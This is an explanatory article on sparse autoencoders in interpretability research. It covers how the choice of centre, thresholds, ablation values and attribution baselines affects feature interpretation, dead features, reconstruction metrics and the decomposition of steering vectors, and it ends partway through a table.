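# How the choice of origin shapes what sparse dictionary features appear to mean

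## Sparse dictionaries and the four places where a zero is chosen

A sparse dictionary is a tool from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its parts. Each internal state of the network is a long list of numbers, which the dictionary rewrites as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call the directions in this set features, and hope that many of them correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, a city or a grammatical plural.

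Most of what researchers say about a feature involves a comparison. A feature is "active" if some number is above a cut-off, and it "matters" if the network's output would have been different had the feature taken another value. Both statements need a reference point, a value that counts as zero or as absence. Sometimes the network does not provide one, and either someone chooses it or the training procedure sets it without anyone noticing. The question is which conclusions about a feature still hold when the reference point changes.

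### From activation vectors to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector and written x. Image models compute one for each patch of the picture. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses vectors of 768 numbers and a dictionary of 8,192 features.

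The numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, web requests, English dialogue and academic citations. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the overlap between directions does little harm because few concepts are present at once.

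If that is right, the direction is the unit to look for. Word vectors gave early support. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, in which the vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed gender vector. It also lists exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A dictionary returns directions even for concepts that aren't represented as directions, so it is safest to follow Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, and reserve "feature" for the learned object, whether or not it matches a concept in the model.

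The common way to learn a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two steps:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a vector b, the centre, from x, multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which has one row for each feature, and adds the encoder biases b_enc to give each feature a score. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero, which gives z, the list of nonnegative feature values. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each value by its feature's direction (a column of W_dec), adds up the results and adds the centre back. Training adjusts these parameters so that x̂ is close to x while only a few features are active.

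SAEs differ mainly in σ. ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the k largest scores on each input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought it to language models. JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold learned for that feature. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) built this older function into SAEs.

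The rebuilt vector never quite matches the original. The difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and it can contain information the network uses. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore writes x as the reconstruction plus an error term and keeps the error as a separate component, so that editing a feature leaves the error unchanged. To judge how large the error is, Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation vector.

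### What a moved origin changes

Suppose activation vectors have only two entries and a feature has the direction (1, 0), which points right. One input gives the vector P = (3, 4) and another gives Q = (5, 4). The table describes both points from three origins. The amount of "right" is the first coordinate, measured from each origin.

| Origin | "Right" in P | "Right" in Q | Q minus P | Angle between P and Q |
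|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 5 | (2, 0) | 14.5° |
| (4, 3) | −1 | 1 | (2, 0) | 90° |
| (6, 3) | −3 | −1 | (2, 0) | 26.6° |

Going from P to Q means moving right by 2, wherever the origin is. A direction keeps its meaning in this sense because it describes a difference between two vectors, and any shift common to both cancels. The gender vector in the king and queen example doesn't depend on the origin for the same reason. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the point in general form.

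How much "right" a point contains, however, depends on the origin. P has three units of it, minus one, or minus three, depending on which origin we use. The effect of doubling the feature in Q also depends on this choice. Measured from (0, 0), doubling takes the first coordinate from 5 to 10, but measured from (4, 3), it takes it from 5 to 6. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), describes the intensity of a linear feature as a position along a ray that shrinks back to zero, and adds in an important footnote that a bias can shift this zero point for all features.

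Angles also depend on the origin. Researchers often measure the similarity of two activation vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine between P and Q is 0.97 from the first origin and 0 from the second. Real activation vectors can be centred far from the origin. *IsoScore* (2021) reports entries between about −32 and 198 for the average vector of GPT-2, an early language model. When a cloud of points is far from the origin, nearly all pairs have a cosine near 1, and subtracting the average can bring the typical cosine near 0 without moving any point relative to the others. Yao and colleagues correctly note that cosines taken after this centring no longer depend on where the origin was. These cosines still depend on the inputs used to compute the average, because a different collection would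 give a different average.

The network does not determine where zero is at its output. A language model has a vector for each token it could produce next. It takes the dot product of each with its final activation vector, then turns the results into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to sum to one. Subtracting the same vector from every token vector multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this freedom to choose the origin. When Bricken and colleagues list how strongly a feature pushes each possible next token, they set the feature's median push to zero because the pushes have no absolute scale. A token that a feature "promotes" is therefore one it promotes more than the median token.

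There is less freedom to choose the origin inside the network. Later layers act on x itself, so adding (4, 3) to every activation vector would change the output unless the later weights changed to match. The table only redescribes the vectors. In the layer that Bricken and colleagues decompose, zero has a clear meaning because each entry is a neuron's output, and a zero means that the neuron is inactive. But it is doubtful that all the neurons are ever inactive at once, and if they never are, the zero vector is an odd baseline for the states that do occur.

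### Four reference points

An SAE and the analyses based on it fix a zero in four places: the centre, the threshold for activity, the value that replaces an ablated feature, and the baseline of an attribution. A small dictionary for the two-dimensional example helps distinguish them. Its three features are right (1, 0), left (−1, 0) and up (0, 1). The encoder rows equal these directions, each encoder bias is −0.5, and σ is ReLU.

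The features describe departures from the centre b. With b = (4, 3), the point P becomes (−1, 1) before encoding. "Left" and "up" each get a value of 0.5, while "right" scores −1.5 and is therefore inactive. If b is (0, 0) and everything else is unchanged, "right" gets 2.5, "up" gets 3.5 and "left" is inactive. Changing only b therefore changes whether "right" appears to be present in the same activation vector.

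The reversal depends on holding the encoder bias fixed. Multiplying out the encoder gives

W_enc(x − b) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b),

so an encoder bias of −4.5 for "right", 3.5 for "left" and −3.5 for "up" restores the first set of scores with no subtraction at all. This is why some SAEs leave the centre out of the encoder, among them those in *Jumping Ahead* and in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They keep a bias in the decoder, which still determines what the SAE rebuilds when no feature fires. Yao and colleagues describe the companion case, where the whole cloud of activation vectors shifts and the biases shift with it: the feature values stay exactly as they were. What an SAE can express is therefore the same with or without the subtraction, provided the encoder has a free bias of its own. The TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues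 has none. What training actually finds is a separate issue, and a badly placed centre can leave many features dead, meaning that they never fire on any input.

Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, calls the subtraction of b the "pre-encoder bias", which sounds like a parameter separate from the decoder bias. In the usual design the two are the same vector, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains. The aircraft study fixes the centre in advance as the average of the training activations. Gao and colleagues also subtract from each activation vector the average of its own entries, which is a single number for each vector and is different from the average over inputs.

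The threshold for activity is the value a score must exceed, once the centre is in place, for a feature to count as active. Consider Q, with b = (4, 3) again. Before the encoder bias, its score for "right" is 1. The ReLU dictionary subtracts 0.5 and records 0.5. In a JumpReLU dictionary with no encoder bias and a threshold of 0.5, the feature is active in exactly the same cases, but the recorded value is the full 1, twice as large. The ReLU version therefore rebuilds Q as (4.5, 3.5), leaving an error of (0.5, 0.5), while the JumpReLU version rebuilds it exactly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU into SAEs to separate the decision whether a feature is active from the estimate of how large it is.

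With TopK, the score a feature needs in order to fire depends on the other features' scores. Suppose k is 1 and the encoder has no bias. At the point (5, 3.5), "right" scores 1, "up" scores 0.5, and "right" fires. At (5, 6), "right" still scores 1 but "up" scores 3, so "right" drops to zero even though nothing has changed along its own direction. A TopK feature value of zero can therefore mean that the feature's score was low or only that other scores were higher. A variant called BatchTopK chooses the largest scores across a batch of inputs during training. Stevens points out that it needs a learned threshold for later use, since otherwise a feature's activity on one input would depend on which other inputs were in the batch.

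An ablation measures what a feature contributes by changing the feature's value and running the network. If z is the feature's value, d its direction and r the replacement value, the activation vector x becomes x + (r − z)d. Researchers have used zero, the feature's average, and its value on another input for r, among other choices. Bricken and colleagues use zero, which subtracts zd from x and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including the reconstruction error. On Q, with the ReLU dictionary, zero ablation of "right" gives (4.5, 4). The first coordinate stays above the centre's 4 because half of the displacement was in the reconstruction error.

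If P and Q are the only inputs and are equally common, the average value of "right" is 0.25. Replacing the feature with its average changes Q to (4.75, 4), a shift half as large as the one from zero ablation. It also changes P to (3.25, 4). The feature is inactive on P, so zero ablation does nothing there, but mean ablation moves the vector to the right and may well change the output. Mean ablation can therefore show an effect for a feature on an input where that feature is inactive.

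The centre does not settle this choice. Feature values are never negative, so every feature that fires at all has an average above zero, even if the centre b is the average of x. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends zero ablation of features on the grounds that a feature is non-zero only when it makes part of x depart from its average, so zero is the natural resting value. That is reasonable for a single vector on which no feature fires, if b really is the average, since the SAE then rebuilds the average. But in the example, the centre's first coordinate is exactly the average of P and Q, and "right" and "left" still average 0.25 each. Their contributions cancel only if neither feature is ablated.

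Finally, an attribution divides credit for an output among features, and its baseline is the feature value from which that credit is measured. The simplest version multiplies the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the feature's value, by the actual value minus the baseline. Suppose the output rises by 4 for each unit of "right". On Q, where the value is 0.5, the feature's credit is 2 against a baseline of zero and 1 against its average of 0.25. Against an input at (6, 4), where the value of "right" is 1.5, its credit is −4. The gradient is the same in all three cases, so the credit becomes negative only because the baseline changed.

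A baseline resembles an ablation value. In a purely linear network, the credit a feature receives would equal the drop in output when the feature is set to its baseline. Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient gives only a first-order estimate of the effect of an actual replacement. Marks and colleagues estimate a feature's effect by multiplying the gradient by the replacement value minus the actual value. Their signs are therefore the opposite of those obtained by subtracting the baseline from the actual value. When they have a pair of contrasting inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", the replacement is the feature's value on the second input. When they have only one input, it is zero. To test whether the selected features account for the model's behaviour, they then set everything outside the selection to its average, so the baseline and the ablation value can differ within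 one paper. A feature can be selected because it differs from zero, then add little in the test because it hardly differs from its average on those inputs.

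## The centre subtracted before encoding

An SAE trained with a centre can be released without one, because the encoder biases can absorb the subtraction of b. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, subtracted the centre throughout training and then folded it into the encoder biases, so users get the same feature values without subtracting anything.

For an SAE with encoder biases, the centre affects only where training starts and how fast it progresses. If the encoder has no biases, the centre also limits which feature values are possible.

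### Encoders with no bias of their own

The TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues relies on the centre alone. Without it, the scores would be W_enc x, and doubling an activation vector would double every score without changing their order, so the same features would activate. For example, with k = 2 and a dictionary of right, left and up, the points (3, 4) and (6, 8) would both use "right" and "up". With the centre at (4, 3), the point (3, 4) uses "left" and "up", while (6, 8) still uses "right" and "up".

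A centre gives the encoder less freedom than a full set of biases would. For GPT-2 small, the centre has 768 numbers, one for each entry of the activation vector, while a large dictionary could have more than 100,000 encoder biases, one for each feature. The decoder also adds b back, so training can't fit b to the encoder alone. In practice the lost freedom seems to make little difference. When Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 130,000 features on GPT-2 small with and without encoder biases, both reached the same reconstruction error, and training converged only slightly more slowly without the biases. They kept the centre in both cases, so the result does not extend to an encoder that has neither.

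### How features can be dead before training

Training usually starts from random encoder rows and encoder biases of zero. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, work out what happens if b is also zero and the activation vectors are far from the origin. Let μ be the average activation vector. The score of a feature with encoder row w is then

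w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The term w · μ is the same for every input. Only w · (x − μ) depends on what the input contains.

The average of P = (3, 4) and Q = (5, 4) is (4, 4). Without subtracting a centre, "left" has a constant part of −4 and a varying part of 1 on P and −1 on Q, so it scores −3 and −5 and never fires. "Right" scores 3 and 5 and fires on both. "Left" therefore looks useless, and "right" looks like a feature of every input. Subtracting the centre (4, 4) before encoding removes the constant part, so "left" fires only on P and "right" only on Q.

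In real networks, the offset often comes from a few entries that are large and nearly constant. Suppose one entry is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on that entry adds about 10 to a feature's score on every input, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10. Either shift can outweigh the rest of the score.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem by the outlier severity, γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖, where σ is the vector of per-entry standard deviations. For P and Q, γ is about 5.7. They derive the share of dead features from γ alone.

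Each encoder row starts as a random unit vector. In d dimensions, its dot product with a fixed vector is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. The constant parts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across features. For a typical feature, the varying part has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d across inputs, so the constant parts are spread γ times as widely as the varying ones.

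A feature with a negative constant part survives if a single input lifts its score above zero. Among N draws from a normal distribution, about one should exceed C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. A feature whose constant part is below −C‖σ‖/√d will probably never fire. Dividing this cut-off by the spread of the constant parts cancels √d and gives

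P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

TopK sets a higher bar, because a feature has to rank among the k largest scores out of n. When γ is large, the constant parts mostly decide this ranking, and nearly the same k features win on every input. The bar is then about t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero on the scale of the constant parts, which gives

P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The formulas then give these rates:

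| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 20 | 42% | 98.6% |
| no limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK figures include the features that are dead under ReLU, since a feature that never scores above zero never fires under TopK either. The TopK approximation is good only when γ is above about 3, so the 3% in the top row is rough. In the bottom row, half of the features point away from the mean and never score above zero. Only the 64 features that point most directly towards the mean ever fire under TopK.

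Simon and colleagues compared γ with the death rates of untrained dictionaries across 454 layers from 19 models of text, images, proteins and genomes. Layers with higher γ tended to have higher death rates, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Correlation across such different models could have other causes, but they also generated artificial data and varied the average and the spread separately. Raising the average or shrinking the spread moved the death rate along the same curve, which is good evidence that the death rate depends on their ratio.

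The ReLU formula works best as an upper bound. It assumes that the varying part is normally distributed, but some layers of ESM3, a protein model, have far more extreme values than a normal distribution would. In one layer the largest varying part typically reached 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to activate features that the formula predicts are dead. Such layers had 5–15% fewer features dead by ReLU than predicted.

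The correlations also depend on how one measures γ. Simon and colleagues rescale every activation vector to the same length before computing γ, though they train the SAEs on the original vectors. They do this because a few very long vectors inflate σ and make γ look small, even though a vector's length multiplies all its scores equally and so doesn't affect which features rank highest. Without this rescaling, the correlation across layers in DINOv3-7B, an image model, was −0.61, so choosing layers by γ would have selected the wrong ones.

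### Why training is slow to repair the offset

In principle, encoder biases could revive every dead feature. "Left" has a constant part of −4, which an encoder bias of 4 would cancel. But a feature that never fires has no effect on the reconstruction, so its encoder row and bias receive no gradient, and gradient descent can't revive the feature by adjusting them.

The centre is different because all features share it, so training can move b using the error on inputs where other features fire. As b approaches μ, the constant part of each dead feature's score shrinks. Simon and colleagues tested this on artificial data with γ = 20 by holding b fixed. Features dead by ReLU then stayed dead for the whole run. Features dead only because of the TopK ranking revived within about 200,000 steps whether or not b could move, because the winning features' scores fall during training and others can then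 enter the top k.

The repair takes much longer when γ is large. When γ was 5 or less, b covered about 99% of the distance to μ within 200,000 steps. When γ was about 20, b had covered 90% after two million steps. When γ was 30 or more, b had covered only 50–70%, and 75–90% of the features were still dead.

One reason is that the gradient for an encoder weight contains the input as a factor, so it grows with the size of the offset, while the gradient for a bias does not. Features that already point towards the mean can therefore adapt quickly. They fire on every input and soon reconstruct μ, which removes most of the error that would have moved b. When Simon and colleagues froze the features so that only b could change, b reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

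These always-on features are easy to misread. The inputs that activate them most strongly may have little in common, because most of each feature's value accounts for the average activation vector, which the centre would otherwise supply. A high firing rate can therefore result from the SAE's origin, so it helps to know the centre before concluding that the network represents something on every token.

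The absolute size of the offset also matters for training, even though it cancels out of the formulas. Simon and colleagues compared AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, with layer 9 of ESM3. Both had γ of about 15 and started with about 98% dead features. But the average vector was about 160 times as long in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, AlphaFold3 still had 98% dead features, while ESM3 had 83%.

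Gao and colleagues had proposed another remedy, an auxiliary loss called AuxK that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. It has limited effect here because it also applies ReLU, so features with negative scores get no signal from it. According to Simon and colleagues, its main benefit is to stop further features from dropping below zero during training. In a middle layer of ESM3 with γ of about 8, about 75% of features were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK. Starting b at the centre of the data kept the share of dead features near zero throughout training.

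### What centring does to the features

Setting b = μ at the start makes the score w · (x − μ), which removes the constant part. Before any training, this reduced the share of dead features from 83% to near zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It helps only with activation vectors themselves, because the difference between two of them does not contain μ, and subtracting μ from it would add an offset.

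Simon and colleagues also tested whether the live features were meaningful, first on artificial data with γ = 40, where they knew the true directions. The average cosine between each true direction and the closest learned feature was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without it.

The ESM3 evaluation used 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. A concept counted as recovered if at least one feature predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

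| Features in the dictionary | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred dictionary did better than an uncentred one with four times as many features, but many of the uncentred features may never have fired. In a similar uncentred run on ESM3, with 64 active features per input instead of the 16 used here, only about 1,400 of the 8,192 ever did. If that is typical, the uncentred dictionary had perhaps 1,400 working features against at most 2,048 in the centred one, which alone would roughly account for the difference in concepts. So the experiment shows that centring makes more of the dictionary usable, but it is weaker evidence that each live feature is better. The artificial data have the same limitation, since the average cosine also falls when a direction has no live feature nearby.

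Subtracting a centre can also create patterns. Bricken and colleagues had found that most features in their widest dictionaries fired extremely rarely. When the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work, he noticed that the encoder rows of these features were nearly parallel, and that their common direction recurred when training started from a different random seed. In February 2024, Anthropic proposed that this direction came from the subtraction. Some neurons were only weakly active on the whole dataset, so after the subtraction the encoder received almost the same non-zero number from each of them every time. A weight of the opposite sign to that number lowers a feature's score on every input, just as a negative encoder bias would. Training pushed the scores of these unsuccessful features down, and the shared direction was one way of doing so. Anthropic presented this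 as a hypothesis with some experimental support, and it fits the fact that the features' decoder directions looked random.

### When subtracting the mean is not enough

Simon and colleagues found that centring made little difference to SAEs trained on GPT-2 or on Pythia, a family of small language models. GPT-2's offset is modest, and SAEs trained on its middle layer ended up with almost no dead features with or without centring. Before training, though, 33% of the features in one late layer of GPT-2 were dead, and centring revived them all.

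Centring removed only some of the dead features in Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. Subtracting the centre reduced the share of dead features from 96% to 73% before training, and about 58% were still dead afterwards. No feature had a permanently negative score any more, but 4 of the 4,096 directions in an alternative coordinate system accounted for 99% of the variance. Features aligned with those directions had the largest scores on almost every input, so the others were never among the top k. PCA whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, removed the dead features entirely. It also changes what the SAE optimises, because an error along a direction that barely varied now counts as much as one along a direction that varied a thousand times more.

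The centre can be the ordinary average or the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. A few very long vectors affect the average much more than the median. The two were close on 15 of the 19 models. On the other four, the average was 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median, and in three of them it also pointed in a quite different direction. The table gives, for each model, the share of features that were dead before training in the layer where the choice of centre made the most difference. ModernBERT is a language model, and the others process images.

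| Model | No centre | Average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four cases, subtracting the average was worse than subtracting nothing. The centre has to be near the typical activation vector, and a few extreme tokens can pull the average away from it.

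Layer normalization subtracts the average of each vector's own entries, so it is not a substitute for subtracting a centre shared across inputs. The vector (1000, 1, −1, 0) has an average entry of 250, and subtracting it gives (750, −249, −251, −250). The large entry remains on every input, and the other entries are now offset too. Normalization then rescales the vector, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that normalization reduced dead features to about 20%, but the SAE recovered fewer concepts than one with no preprocessing. On artificial data, normalization did not solve the problem at all.

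An SAE with no dead features can still fail to be sparse. Centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead features on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, but more than 640 features were active on each input, more than ten times the target of 64. A strong sparsity penalty can also kill features during training, even with a good initialisation. In a ReLU SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the strongest penalty left about 80% of features dead despite centring.

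### Explained compared with what

The centre also affects how good an SAE appears to be. Researchers often report the share of the activation vectors that the reconstruction explains, which they calculate by comparing its squared error with that of a trivial prediction. That prediction can be zero, in which case its average squared error is the average squared length of the vectors, sometimes called their energy, or it can be the average vector, in which case the error is their variance.

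The average squared length of x is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². Suppose an SAE has no working features and always outputs μ, which is also what mean ablation of the whole layer would do. Its average squared error is ‖σ‖², so the share of energy it explains is

1 − ‖σ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²) = γ² / (1 + γ²)

This is 50% at γ = 1, 98.5% at γ = 8 and 99.75% at γ = 20. The share of variance explained is zero in every case.

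A poor dictionary can therefore get a high score. If γ is 8 and the variance is 1, the energy is 65. An SAE that explains 99% of the energy has an error of 0.65, so it misses 65% of the variance. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem because their baseline is the average vector. The score of 0.998 in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* is also unaffected, because it is based on variance and the vectors were already centred.

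Explained variance can also mislead when one direction holds most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models and found that a single direction held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The cause is a few huge values that the models produce at certain positions, often on the first token of a text. An SAE can score highly by reconstructing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. If the direction holds a share w₁ of the variance, the share missed elsewhere is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the share missed overall. In GPT-2, where w₁ is 0.97, SAEs that explained 99.6% of the variance missed about 14% of the variance outside the direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% and missed 33%. The effect is smaller in some published SAEs, such as Gemma Scope 2, the successor to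 *Gemma Scope*, where the share missed outside the direction was about 2.1 times the share missed overall.

Delisle and Tan extend the idea of a centre. They remove each vector's component along the dominant direction before encoding and add it back after decoding, so the amount removed varies between inputs, whereas a fixed centre is the same for all of them. This reduced the error outside the direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models they tested. It also changed which features looked important. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when each one was set to zero, and checked whether the top 50 had close matches in an SAE trained from another random start. In the affected models, only 4–39.5% had matches at first, but 73–99.5% did once the dominant direction bypassed the SAE. Most of the features that had seemed most important therefore resulted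 from how a particular training run happened to divide up one direction.

### How practice has varied

Researchers have disagreed about centring since the first large SAEs, mostly without testing it. Bricken and colleagues subtracted a bias, b, before encoding, and reported that biases were quite important in their toy models. It's unclear what value they initialised b to, because Gao and colleagues say it was the geometric median and Simon and colleagues say it was the average.

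By April 2024, Anthropic had dropped the subtraction. Its encoder computed ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), with the encoder and decoder biases both starting at zero, and fewer than 1% of the features were dead at the end of training. This is weak evidence against centring, because the team had changed several other things at once and said that it had not tested each decision separately. It was also working with language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried, but the same recipe could fail badly on a protein model.

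Two months later, Gao and colleagues went back to subtracting a centre and started it at the geometric median. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) adopts the same design. *Gemma Scope* also subtracts b during training but starts it at zero, so at the first step its encoder is no better centred than Anthropic's. The subtraction adds a shared vector that training can move.

In January 2025, Anthropic described a method that still omits the subtraction but has a similar effect. Before training, the team uses a sample of the data to set each encoder bias so that the feature fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of features. With a million features, that is 1% of inputs. A feature whose constant part is −4 needs a bias 4 higher than it would if that part were zero, so this procedure cancels the offset separately for each feature. The team thinks the procedure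 matters for avoiding dead features, though it did not report a run without it.

There is still no standard for whether to subtract a centre before encoding. Among TopK designs, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) both have encoder biases, but only the first also has a centre. The two encoders can compute the same functions. But unless someone sets its biases from data, as Anthropic does, the one without a centre starts training with the full offset of the model it is applied to, and its encoder has no shared vector that training could adjust to remove that offset.

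## Steering vectors and negative values

Training fits an SAE's centre and biases to activation vectors, but researchers also use SAEs to interpret steering vectors. They add these vectors to a model's activation vectors during a run to push its output towards some behaviour, such as refusing requests or writing fantasy. A steering vector has as many entries as an activation vector, so an SAE can take it as input. However, a steering vector is usually the difference between two averages of activation vectors. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the mean that all activation vectors share, but the encoder still corrects for that mean. A feature can also be weaker in the first average than in the second, and the SAE cannot represent this decrease because its feature values are never negative.

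### Steering vectors and the shared mean

Researchers usually make a steering vector by averaging the activation vectors on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that don't. This subtraction cancels the mean μ.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, showed what happens when a steering vector still contains the model's mean activation. They wanted vectors for behaviours with no obvious opposite, such as writing in a particular genre, so they had no second average to subtract. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up which tokens each average matched best. The top five were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted an average over general training text,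 the fantasy vector matched "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector matched "victorious" and "triumph".

Subtracting the mean also improved steering. On six simple tasks in the model GPT-J-6B, such as naming a country's capital, it raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% when vectors were added at layer 15. Most of the gain came from two tasks. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes the problem as dilution, since the shared offset carries no information about the task. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the subtraction did not help at every layer, and Jorgensen and colleagues could not predict where it would help from how far the activation vectors lay from the origin.

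Researchers still have to choose what to subtract. A fantasy vector measured relative to sports stories would also point away from sport, so it differs from one measured relative to general text.

### The zero-vector test

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, gave the first clear demonstration of what goes wrong when an SAE encodes such a vector. They built a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 290 pairs of prompts. Each pair asked the same multiple-choice question and ended with a different answer. The model was the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and the vector came from layer 14, where steering worked best. They encoded it with a *Gemma Scope* SAE of 16,384 features, then encoded a vector of zeros for comparison. These were the strongest features, with their values in brackets:

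| Rank | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4888 (95.04) | 4888 (89.06) |
| 2 | 15603 (36.34) | 15603 (35.94) |
| 3 | 12695 (22.64) | 7589 (19.80) |
| 4 | 7589 (18.89) | 15471 (11.84) |
| 5 | 2350 (11.35) | 2350 (10.74) |

A zero vector's feature values come entirely from the encoder biases. Four of the five features that seem to describe corrigibility are also on the zero vector's feature list. Feature 12695 is the exception, and more than half of its value must come from the steering vector. Steering vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, have the same two features at the top.

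The small dictionary of right, left and up, with its centre at (4, 3) and encoder biases of −0.5, shows how this happens. The difference between Q = (5, 4) and P = (3, 4) is (2, 0), which points right. The encoder subtracts the centre and gets (−2, −3), so only "left" activates, at 1.5. Decoding this without adding the centre back gives (−1.5, 0), which would steer the wrong way. The zero vector also activates only "left", at 3.5. An SAE without an explicit centre behaves the same way if its encoder biases have absorbed the subtraction, as they have in *Gemma Scope*.

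Steering vectors are much shorter than activation vectors, but Mayne and colleagues found that scaling them up before encoding doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activation vectors have a large negative component along feature 4888, whatever the text. The SAE offsets it with an encoder bias of 86.20, which leaves a typical score near zero. (A zero input should return exactly the bias, so this figure and the 89.06 in the table don't quite agree.) The subtraction that produces a steering vector removes the negative component, and scaling the result doesn't restore it.

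In the small dictionary, a steering vector of (0, 1) activates "left" at 3.5. A vector ten times as long activates "up" at 6.5, but "left" stays at 3.5 because the vector has no horizontal part to cancel it. Scaling makes the problem worse for feature 4888, because the corrigibility vector adds about 6 to the value that the bias alone produces. A vector ten times as long would bring the total to about 149.

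Adding the mean back before encoding would deal with the biases. If the mean is (4, 4), the vector (2, 0) becomes (6, 4), and "right" is active at 1.5, as it should be. But "left" is inactive, so this reading doesn't show that the vector also lowers "left" in an activation vector like P.

### Negative parts

If activation vectors are sums of features with non-negative values, the differences between them must include negative values. Mayne and colleagues found that, of the features that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative prompts. This alone is weak evidence, because random differences would also split about evenly. The 100 features with the largest average differences are better evidence. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of them had negative differences. Encoding the steering vector directly cannot give any feature a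 negative value.

An SAE can also represent a negative component of a steering vector as a positive value on a different feature. Feature 14004 fired strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so the steering vector should lower it, but the SAE gave it a value of zero. Its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, so moving one unit against 14004 also moves 0.82 units along 3517. The SAE therefore gave 3517 a positive value, although that feature rarely fired on prompts of either kind. Someone reading the list of active features would look for a concept that the vector adds, although it is simpler to describe the vector as removing a different one.

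### Encode both, then subtract

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the positive and negative activation vectors separately, then subtracting the feature values. Each input is then an ordinary activation vector, and the differences can be positive or negative.

| | Right | Left | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode Q − P | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
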